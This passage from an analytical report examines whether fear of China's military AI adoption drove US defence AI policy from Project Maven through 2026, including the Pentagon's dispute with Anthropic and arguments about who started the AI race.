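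Chinese purchasing may have grown since 2020. The 2020 sample contains about 43 AI-related contracts a month, and the 2023–24 sample about 119. But the difference doesn't measure growth, because researchers used a list of keywords to select the earlier sample from equipment contracts, while the later sample also covers services.

The PLA's requests to suppliers in 2023–24 are the best evidence that it is trying to move fast, because many gave suppliers only three to six months. The PLA wanted software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and tools to predict world events from news and other public sources. Many requests concerned finding American ships and submarines or countering American satellites.

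Probasco and colleagues infer from the small budgets that many of these projects were trials, and they found no requests for major weapons systems. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the documents which projects produced something the PLA adopted. A supplier may also have missed a six-month deadline set by the buyer. The researchers used a language model to select and translate the documents, and checked a large subset by hand. They do not cite individual requests, which are no longer online, so other scholars cannot easily check their reading.

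Analysts sometimes fail to distinguish these stages. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET researchers write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but the evidence they describe is procurement documents, including requests to deploy Chinese models. A request to deploy an existing model is closer to use than a request to invent something, but it doesn't show that the PLA is using the model.

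Some bids for PLA contracts are dishonest. In February 2026 the PLA barred Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a firm of 266 people, from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified documents. QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes such violations as common in PLA purchasing.

### Chinese companies and Chinese caution

Close to three-quarters of the 338 repeat suppliers in CSET's study reported no state ownership, which complicates American officials' frequent explanation that China's supposed speed comes from its government's power over companies. These firms won 764 contracts. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, and many advertise products for both civilian and military customers. State-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties still do much of the work, and they account for eleven of the fifteen organisations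 that won the most contracts.

These firms seem to be competing for military business because they want it. CSET could not tell whether Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion was responsible. The data cannot rule out pressure, since a company that would like to refuse the PLA may not dare to do so publicly, and many private suppliers in the 2021 study had received money, staff or other help from the state. Access to willing companies is an advantage for the PLA, but it is different from the power to order companies to help, and Washington could gain some of that access by becoming a better customer.

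The claim that China accepts more risk has even less support. In an interview with Lawfare, Bresnick described a common American concern that China, feeling the need to catch up, would cut corners on testing. But many of the writers he read warned that unreliable AI might hit civilians or friendly troops, or start or escalate a war, and that no one could explain some of its decisions.

Zeng found very little caution in his sample, probably because he and Bresnick searched for different things. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would bring up specialists in how wars start. Even the writers Bresnick found generally wanted China to develop the weapons. Fedasiuk and colleagues found a similar split. Some officers expressed serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, while PLA-linked laboratories worked on AI for recognising targets and directing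 fire.

The PLA could also take more risk without choosing to. Several Chinese authors complained that it lacked the standards and facilities to test AI properly. If they are right, the PLA may field faulty systems because it cannot find the faults.

### American delays

The complaint about American purchasing is the best supported part of the argument, because the Pentagon made the same complaint about itself in 2018. Probasco and colleagues also see the PLA's short deadlines as a reason to reform American purchasing. But many of the PLA's requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes new companies. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, by contrast, exists partly to work with start-ups.

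Testing takes time, but the PLA's experience suggests that skipping it does not produce usable AI sooner. Its experts want more testing because soldiers will not trust or use untested systems. Some Chinese authors claimed that the United States had delayed expanding its drone forces so that it could first get its existing drones to work together.

The effect of technology companies' objections is harder to assess. A company that objects can deny the Pentagon its product, but another firm may supply something similar. Chaillan was right that such objections exist, and officials still seem to regard them as an obstacle, since the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of companies' AI in 2026. But there is little public evidence of how much delay the objections have caused, or of how that compares with the time lost to budgets and paperwork.

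### Haste against delay

Paul Scharre, who denied that AI competition is an arms race, has long argued that haste is the greater danger. In "Killer Apps", a 2019 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he warned that fear of losing a race could lead countries to deploy unsafe AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* draws on his article to explain how this might happen. A state that wants to be first shortens a weapon's testing and fields it before understanding what it will do. If this appears to succeed, other states copy it. The first state then loses its advantage, and everyone has less reliable weapons than before.

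Supporters of faster adoption reply that delay can also get people killed. Troops may die because they lack a useful tool, and an enemy may be more willing to attack if it sees obsolete forces. The Pentagon made the second point in 2018, when it warned that challenges to the American advantage would weaken its ability to deter aggression.

An example with invented numbers shows how the disagreement depends on the chance of a serious flaw. Suppose an army at war has a new tool that warns of approaching drones and would save three lives a month. Testing it for two more months would lose six lives. But the tool may have a flaw that makes it miss drones in heavy rain, which would kill 20 soldiers before anyone noticed, and the extra testing would find it. Fielding the tool at once would lead to two deaths on average if the chance of such a flaw is 10%, and ten if it is 50%. The army should wait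 if the chance is above 30%, because the expected deaths from the flaw would then exceed the six from the delay.

In peacetime a military AI tool saves no lives, so delaying it sacrifices only practice and deterrence. Because the United States and China are not at war, the case for rushing rests largely on deterrence and on the possibility that a war might start soon. Deterrence is a weaker reason for haste than it seems. A rival who suspects that a system doesn't work will not fear it much, and Chinese authors were already writing about how an enemy could corrupt training data or deceive image-recognition software.

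Whether delay or haste is the greater danger therefore depends on the system. Software that predicts when an engine will need repair can go to units early, because a mistake usually does little harm and mechanics can catch it. A weapon that selects targets, or a system that advises leaders in a nuclear crisis, could do irreversible harm on its first day. The argument for speed is strongest for the most routine uses of AI, and much of the American military bureaucracy could move faster on those without weakening the tests that Scharre wants to protect.

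### Which military is ahead in actual use

By late 2026 the United States was probably ahead in using AI in combat. Its Maven Smart System helps commanders make decisions and select targets, and US forces have reportedly used AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. China has had no comparable war in which to use its own systems. But deployment speed also includes how quickly ordinary units come to rely on AI day to day, and no public count compares how many do so in each military.

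The PLA has gone beyond planning. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a parade in September 2025 that featured ground robots, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. The parade shows that China has built the vehicles, but not how well their software works or whether units train with them.

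Bresnick doubts that the PLA has enough skilled staff to make world-class military AI. The PLA also depends on foreign chips, and requests from 2023 and 2024 listed processors designed by Nvidia and AMD. Probasco and colleagues nevertheless warn that the American lead in the most advanced models does not guarantee a lead in military deployment. The Pentagon made the same argument in 2018. Thousands of Chinese requests now support it, but there is still no measure of what the PLA has put into service.

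## What that fear changed in American military policy

### Project Maven

The Pentagon's first large programme to put modern AI into regular use began before most officials were worrying about Chinese deployment speed. American drones over Iraq and Syria recorded far more video than analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, created a team to bring in software that could pick out vehicles, people and buildings in the footage. Its work became known as Project Maven.

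Work wrote that the Pentagon needed to "do much more, and move much faster" with AI. He wanted the team to work in 90-day sprints, starting with the campaign against Islamic State. He referred to "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors" without naming China, but his speeches on the Third Offset leave little doubt that China was one of them. China's 2017 plan came out almost three months later, so it cannot have prompted Maven.

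The project's team had software in use in the Middle East by the end of 2017, about eight months after Work's order. Google supplied some of the technology, but many of its employees protested, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew its contract. Other companies continued the work, which grew into the Maven Smart System.

In a June 2026 court filing, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system's use in the war with Iran. The system included a government version of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Stanley's figures don't show how often American forces hit the wrong target.

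### The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the 2018 strategy

In May 2018 James Mattis privately told President Trump that the country needed a national AI strategy. He quoted an article by former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who worried more about AI's effect on human reason than about the PLA. The next month Mattis's deputy, Patrick Shanahan, created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread AI through the armed services.

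Shanahan wanted more "speed and agility" in delivering AI, and a strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety. He justified the centre by citing that January's National Defense Strategy, which named China and Russia as the main competitors. The services had to coordinate their larger AI projects with the JAIC, but it had little power to compel them. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, concluded in 2019 that the JAIC's authority and resources did not match its mandate. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

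The Pentagon cited China as a reason for its 2018 AI strategy, a summary of which it published in February 2019. Officials warned that other countries, "particularly China and Russia", were investing heavily in military AI and could erode American advantages. They also warned that failing to adopt AI would leave American forces with irrelevant equipment. But their evidence about China concerned investment, and they did not compare how quickly the two militaries were putting AI into service.

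Officials also made leadership in military ethics and AI safety one of the strategy's five main aims, and in February 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Rivalry with China was probably one motive. The same officials accused China and Russia of using AI in ways that raised questions about human rights, and having its own rules allowed the Pentagon to present itself as different.

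### The autonomous weapons directive

The Pentagon's main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The directive covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not ban these weapons, but they must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they must pass realistic tests. Senior officials must approve some of them before development and again before fielding.

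The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. It kept the standard of human judgment and the two approvals, added the 2020 ethical principles and set up a working group to advise on the reviews. It also exempted some supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships. By making the review process clearer, the revision could help weapons enter service as well as restrain them.

The directive does not mention any foreign country. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks attributed the revision to rapid advances in technology, and the Pentagon's rules called for an update after ten years. Both the timing and the content can be explained without fear of China. The revision's effect is hard to judge because the Pentagon does not routinely publish which weapons have gone through review.

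### Replicator

Hicks was much more direct about China that August, when she announced Replicator, a programme to field cheap autonomous drones. She said it would help overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass", meaning more ships, more missiles and more people. The Pentagon planned to have several thousand drones in service within 18 to 24 months, by August 2025 at the latest, and to spend about $1 billion over two budget years.

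Of these measures, Replicator is most plausibly a response to China. Hicks named the country, and the size of the programme followed from the size of Chinese forces. But she was worried about the number of Chinese weapons, not how quickly the PLA was putting AI into them. The programme would have made sense against a large Chinese fleet with no AI. Hicks also wanted to show that the Pentagon could buy new technology quickly, and said the drones would follow its existing rules on autonomy.

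By the deadline the Pentagon had reportedly delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that some models were unreliable and others too expensive or slow to make in quantity, and that the Pentagon had struggled to find software that could control different manufacturers' drones together. These problems suggest that a faster schedule does little good if the product is not ready, and a stronger fear of China would not have solved them.

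Hegseth has since reorganised the work. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that in July 2026 he ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. At the end of September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology. The Pentagon had been making that complaint about itself since 2018.

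### The strategy of January 2026

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued its AI strategy on 9 January 2026 as a six-page memorandum from Hegseth. It was one of three coordinated memoranda, which Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He chose seven projects to set the pace for the rest of the department. They range from GenAI.mil, which gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, to Agent Network, which develops AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

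Most of the orders have deadlines:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Put the newest commercial models into use | 30 days after their public release |
| Explain any refusal to share data with the chief AI office | 7 days |
| Choose at least three more projects in each service, command and agency | 30 days |
| Submit plans for hiring AI specialists | 60 days |
| Set benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | 90 days |
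| Put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts | 180 days |
| Demonstrate the seven projects to users | Six months |

The 30-day limit for new models is the most demanding, because it applies again with every release. A new model may follow instructions differently or make different mistakes, so anyone who has built a tool on the old model should retest it with the new one. With several companies releasing models every few months, that testing would be almost constant. A company could allow more time for it by giving the Pentagon early access, since the 30 days start only at public release. Hegseth made the ability to meet this schedule a primary criterion for buying models.

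He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in law. He listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" had to be removed, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing. The board cannot waive the testing of major weapons that Congress has written into law. But Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. There is no public record of whether it has done so.

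Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and he gave no evidence for the comparison. He also applied it to every project, although haste is far more dangerous with an agent that helps choose targets than with a chatbot that drafts routine documents.

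The incentives also favour speed. Officials must report how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend largely on these figures. Exercises without meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Measuring the effect on missions could reveal some failures, but Hegseth set no separate measure of reliability in the unclassified text. Officers therefore have more reason to use a doubtful tool than to report that it does not work.

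Hegseth never named China in this memorandum, but he wrote of an "AI arms race" and of adversaries, which obviously include China. He believed that the United States was ahead and should build on its lead, and he described the race as fuelled by commercial innovation. His chief complaint was about the Pentagon itself. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, shared it and has emphasised that the department historically made too little use of AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

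The text may leave out China partly because Trump was planning to meet Xi that year. Even so, it is poor evidence that officials thought the PLA was adopting AI faster. It shows that by 2026 they could justify the demand for speed without that claim.

There is some evidence that adoption accelerated. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an unnamed official said that the Pentagon had put a version of Google's Gemini into use four days after its commercial release. That is well within the 30-day limit, but it is a single example from an official who was defending the department's record, and it does not show how well the model worked.

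### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security system. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". He gave them 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in such models from several suppliers.

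Trump blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy and for dependence on single suppliers. Meanwhile, he wrote, "our competitors" had kept deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. This is closer to the fear of Chinese deployment than anything in Hegseth's strategy, but Trump does not name China either. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also does not mention China, and emphasises growing demand from users and the faults of Biden's policy.

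The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that Trump wanted to protect American models from Chinese distillation. That is a reasonable interpretation, but Trump referred only to "malicious distillation attacks", without naming China.

The memorandum also deals with safety, and commentators disagree about whether it makes policy more or less cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups it with an executive order on AI security from the same week and sees a more "custodial" approach. The privacy group EPIC reached the opposite conclusion in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from careful governance to rapid adoption.

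Each reading has some support. Trump required AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defined each term. "Controllable", for example, means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. He gave security officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and asked for plans for a test range if Congress provides the money. Hegseth's strategy includes nothing comparable.

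But the order to adopt models took effect immediately, and the testing methods were not due until October. For four months, agencies had to adopt models quickly without a common testing standard, although their own tests still applied. Trump also cancelled Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The guidance had listed forbidden uses of AI, such as removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's own text has no such list, but he ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, which may restore some of these limits.

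The autonomous weapons directive also had to be updated by the same 90-day deadline, 3 September. Trump wanted yearly reviews after that, but did not specify in his instructions whether the standard of human judgment should change. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. In July, Tan argued for a smaller change in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), because people could not agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon.

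The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Trump named no company, but he was almost certainly thinking of Anthropic.

### The dispute with Anthropic

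Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes, a term that Hegseth's January strategy required in every new AI contract.

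The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the dispute raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way. Trump and Hegseth then accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a "supply chain risk", which allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

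Control over the technology mattered more to Hegseth than deployment speed. Claude was already running on classified networks, and the two uses Anthropic forbade were a small part of what the military might do with it. The Pentagon still rejected Anthropic's terms and chose to replace a working product, even though that would take time. By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

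The Pentagon's answer was that commanders cannot rely on a product, however early they got it, if its supplier can decide in the middle of a war that an operation breaks its rules. Losing one supplier may also cause little delay when others are available. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

The order to contractors went less smoothly. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from the software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing Pentagon business. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) attributes the instruction to the Air Force Research Laboratory and reports that its deadline was earlier than the Pentagon's own. By mid-August the contractors had heard that they could ignore the instruction for now.

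The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had meanwhile kept using Anthropic's products. Its senior officials argued that protecting the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. They were also testing whether it could break into foreign networks. ChinaTechNews quotes a recently departed senior official who thought that giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". These objections may have contributed to the August reversal, but so may the lawsuits or the difficulty of finding every piece of Anthropic's software in a weapon.

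The Pentagon put control first when it could replace Claude, but made an exception for Mythos, which it could not replace. Fear of foreign rivals seems to have helped Anthropic here. Officials cited "disarmament", a worry about what an opponent will have, as a reason to keep the company's model. When Hegseth and his spokesman later celebrated a court victory, they talked about national security and the troops but did not mention China.

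The courts have reached different conclusions, partly because the Pentagon used two separate laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found one designation unlawful. She wrote that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable basis to think it would sabotage its model. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite the ruling and remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*) took this as a sign of disagreement within the administration.

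On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October seventeen former officials from both parties asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

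If the former officials are right, the designation could slow the adoption of AI in the long run, because companies with useful products might decide that a Pentagon contract is too risky to sign. Others may instead accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers. How companies respond will affect deployment speed more than the months spent replacing Claude.

### Causes other than China

The war in Ukraine explains much of the American interest in drones. When Hegseth loosened the rules for buying small drones in July 2025, he wrote that they had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. He also complained that America's adversaries together made millions of cheap drones a year, so rivalry with China played a part. But European armies with no plans to fight China were also buying drones because of the war in Ukraine, and the Pentagon would very likely have bought more even without that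 rivalry.

Commercial progress explains the Pentagon's rush to adopt language models better than fear of China does. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared, Hicks set up a task force to study what such models could do for the military. The PLA had fielded nothing that required one then. Hegseth's 30-day limit is likewise tied to the release schedules of American companies. Without those companies, he would have had no new models to hurry into use, even if he still feared China.

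AI companies wanted the contracts as well. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, the same as Anthropic's. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth introduced his AI plans the following January at the headquarters of SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, and named Stanley chief AI officer there. Suppliers gain when the Pentagon makes quick adoption a condition of funding, but that doesn't show that they wrote the policy. Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 both gave up military business over how the Pentagon might use their work.

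Changes of administration had the largest effect on safeguards. Biden's 2024 memorandum warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not adopt AI with "responsible speed". Trump's 2026 memorandum expresses much the same worry. Biden's officials responded to that worry with a list of forbidden uses, which Trump cancelled. Both administrations shared the fear, so it cannot by itself explain why their safeguards differed.

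In May 2025 Hegseth also made a cut unrelated to AI policy, reducing the office that oversees the operational testing of major weapons to 46 people, roughly half its previous size. He cited savings and duplicated work. The Pentagon therefore had fewer independent testers eight months later, when it told its staff to adopt new models within 30 days.

The documents that name China as a reason did not cut safeguards. The 2018 strategy led to new ethical principles, and Hicks announced Replicator as a programme that would follow the existing rules. The 2026 strategy and memorandum, which removed limits or made them easier to waive, refer only to adversaries and competitors. Officials may have had China in mind without writing it down. ChinaTechNews reports that when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people inside the Trump administration replied, "What about China?" That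 reply is better evidence of the fear than either 2026 document, but it concerned AI development in general, not the testing of weapons.

Fear of China shaped Replicator most clearly, and it also helped justify the JAIC and the 2018 strategy. It probably made it easier to win support for the 2026 directives, but the pace of commercial AI and the new administration's dislike of its predecessor's rules explain more of their content.

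| Measure | China as a stated reason | Speed | Result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, April 2017 | No; "adversaries and competitors" | 90-day sprints | In use within about eight months; still in service | Little change |
| JAIC, June 2018 | Indirectly, through the National Defense Strategy | Faster delivery of AI | Limited authority; merged in 2022 | Commitment to ethics and safety |
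| AI strategy, 2018 | Yes, with Russia | Warning against failure to adopt AI | JAIC became the focal point | Added: ethical principles in 2020 |
| Autonomous weapons directive, January 2023 | No | Clearer reviews | Effect on approvals not public | Mostly kept; some added, one exemption widened |
| Replicator, August 2023 | Yes | Thousands of drones in 18–24 months | Reportedly hundreds by the deadline | Kept |
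| AI strategy, January 2026 | No; "adversaries" | New models within 30 days | One model reportedly in use after four days | Cut: waivers, "any lawful use" |
| National security memorandum, June 2026 | No; "competitors" | New models "without delay" | New purchasing and testing rules ordered | Mixed: Biden's limits cancelled, common tests ordered |
| Anthropic designation, 2026 | No | Control put ahead of speed | Claude largely replaced; courts divided | A supplier's limits rejected |

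## The argument that the United States started the race

Critics can make a good case that the United States started the AI race. In 2014 and 2015 the Pentagon made AI central to a military strategy aimed partly at China, when the PLA had no comparable policy. The White House published its national AI reports in October 2016, nine months before China's State Council released its 2017 AI plan. American executives and politicians then began to talk about winning, and in October 2022 Washington cut China off from the most advanced chips. China's comparable steps came later, with Xi Jinping endorsing military intelligentization in October 2017 and Beijing restricting exports of metals used in chips in August 2023.

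Politicians in both American parties adopted the view of AI as a race to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who said at a hearing in May 2025 that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who said at the same hearing that "we want to win against China". Joe Biden had insisted in his farewell address in January 2025 that America, not China, must lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

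One American step before a Chinese one could be chance, but four suggest that China was following the United States. However, for two of the four, the national plan and the language of winning, which country went first depends on what counts as a start.

### Five meanings of "started"

If the race began with the first government AI programme, the United States started it. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on machine vision, speech recognition and a self-driving vehicle. Its backers saw Japan and the Soviet Union as the rivals, not China. China's 863 Plan, which funded early AI research, followed in 1986.

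Whether the United States or China had the first national AI strategy depends on what counts as one. Chinese ministries issued their "Internet+" AI plan in May 2016, five months before the White House reports. Those reports only made recommendations, so if they count, a plan with market targets from several ministries seems to count too, even if it was an industrial programme without the State Council's authority. If a strategy must be a plan that the whole government has to carry out, China's came first, with the State Council's 2017 plan. Many lists of national AI strategies begin with Canada, which announced one in March 2017.

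The United States was clearly first with a military plan. The plan can be dated from either November 2014, when Chuck Hagel announced it, or December 2015, when Robert Work put AI at its centre. The Pentagon also published a summary of an AI strategy in 2019, and the PLA has never published an equivalent.

It is harder to say who first called the contest a race. American companies were doing so in 2017. Transformer cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that year, by the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, which presented the contest as at least as important as the space race. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task as well as people. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.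 Vladimir Putin added to the excitement in September 2017 by telling Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

But China's State Council had already set a goal of getting ahead, opening its July 2017 plan with a promise to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. The White House's 2016 reports contain nothing so competitive, and the White House did not put "race" in the title of an AI strategy until July 2025. Americans popularised the word, but partly in reaction to the Chinese plan, which Transformer itself identifies as the source of American fears of losing.

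The first hostile measure was probably American. In February 2015 the Commerce Department restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, which it linked to work on nuclear weapons. In October 2019 it restricted sales to several Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and iFlytek, over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Unlike the chip controls of October 2022, neither measure was meant to hold back Chinese AI in general. If theft counts as a hostile measure, the first was probably Chinese. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies, though the companies made such things as steel, solar panels and nuclear power stations, not AI.

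| Meaning of "started" | Who came first | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First programme | United States, 1983 | Very little, but the programme was not aimed at China |
| First national strategy | China, May 2016 | United States, October 2016, if ministry plans don't count; China, July 2017, if only binding plans count |
| First military plan | United States, 2014 or 2015 | Only the date is in doubt |
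| First to call it a race | American companies and commentators, 2017 | China's government, July 2017, if a stated goal of getting ahead counts |
| First hostile measure | United States, 2015 or 2022 | China, by 2014, if stealing technology counts |

The critics' argument is therefore well supported on military planning and supplies, but China has at least as good a claim to have gone first on the national plan and the language of competition.

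### How far back to look

Either country can look like the aggressor, depending on where the account begins. The Pentagon presented the Third Offset as an answer to Chinese and Russian missiles, so a critic who begins in 2014 leaves out the events that led to it. China had its own reasons for building the missiles. After Washington sent two aircraft-carrier groups towards Taiwan in March 1996, Chinese officers concluded that they needed a way to keep American carriers out. Washington had sent the carriers because China was firing missiles into the sea near the island, which it had begun doing in 1995 after Taiwan's president visited the United States.

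The best reply is that the charge concerns AI, not the whole military rivalry. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had been building up its fleet since 1898, but Britain introduced this kind of ship to the rivalry, and Germany then had to build its own. Similarly, the Pentagon could have answered Chinese missiles with only conventional measures, such as more submarines or bases spread over more islands, but it also chose AI and autonomy, and Work publicized the choice.

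This reply succeeds, but the comparison also shows that moving first may have made little difference. Japan and the United States were already planning similar battleships in 1906, so Britain hastened a change that was coming anyway. Chinese engineers had been working on military AI since the 1980s, and by 2015 companies everywhere were making the technology better and cheaper. The Pentagon brought AI into the rivalry with China sooner, but probably not much sooner, than would have happened otherwise.

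### China's own ambitions

A different objection is that China would have wanted to lead in AI without any American example. Its AI planning began before the White House reports, and its broader ambition to lead in technology was older still. Made in China 2025, published in 2015, set goals for ten industries, including railway equipment, ships and farm machinery. In May 2016 the Communist Party and the State Council published an outline innovation strategy, which aimed to put China in the front rank of innovative countries by 2030 and make it a world power in science and technology by 2050. Beijing sets such goals routinely, and those for railway equipment can't have been a response to an American national strategy to dominate that industry, because Washington had none.

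Lis Siegel, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who studies how the race story spread, takes much the same view of the 2017 plan. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she called it a "dreamy shopping list" and one step in a long Chinese tradition of thinking about national greatness through science. She added that the provinces that carry out such plans compete mostly with each other for money from Beijing, not with foreigners.

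Critics can answer that even this tradition has American origins. Four Chinese scientists proposed the 863 Plan to Deng Xiaoping in March 1986, largely because Ronald Reagan's programme for shooting down missiles from space had alarmed them. This is a fair point about the 1980s, but those events happened too long ago to explain a policy of 2016 or 2017.

Their better answer comes from David Edelman, who worked on cyber and technology policy in the Obama White House. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he said Xi would probably have called for fully Chinese chips anyway. But he doubted that Xi would have found enough support at home for such an expensive project if American statements and restrictions had not strengthened the nationalists in Beijing. He asked whether Washington had created a "self-fulfilling prophecy", and added that nobody may ever know. His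 argument is plausible for chips, because the restrictions are severe and replacing foreign suppliers is enormously expensive. It does little to support the claim that America started the race in 2016, when Washington had taken hardly any of these measures.

The critics also disagree about how far China was following its own domestic motives. Some accuse Washington of provoking China into a race, which is consistent with China watching Washington closely and copying its moves. Others accuse Washington of inventing a race that China never joined, which requires China to be busy with its own development and paying much less attention to America. Both accusations can be true only if they concern different contests, such as military AI and AGI, or different years.

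### First movers and blame

A country that starts a race is not necessarily to blame for it, because it may have taken a step it believed was harmless, and the country that moved second may have acted much more aggressively. The White House reports of 2016 made mostly modest recommendations. If China's 2017 plan had been a response to them, it would have been far out of proportion.

States are more likely to provoke each other unintentionally with AI than with many other technologies. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, centres on "dual-use distinguishability", or how easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This is low for AI. A Chinese officer who reads about new American image-recognition software can't tell whether it will sort holiday photographs or find missile launchers, and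 an American officer has the same difficulty with Chinese software. That uncertainty can start a security dilemma.

The best reply is that the leader has more choice than the follower. In 2014 the United States could have held back a little in military AI and still been ahead, while China would have fallen further behind by doing the same. If officials can foresee that a step will frighten a rival, and can meet the same need in a less alarming way, they bear some responsibility for what the rival does next.

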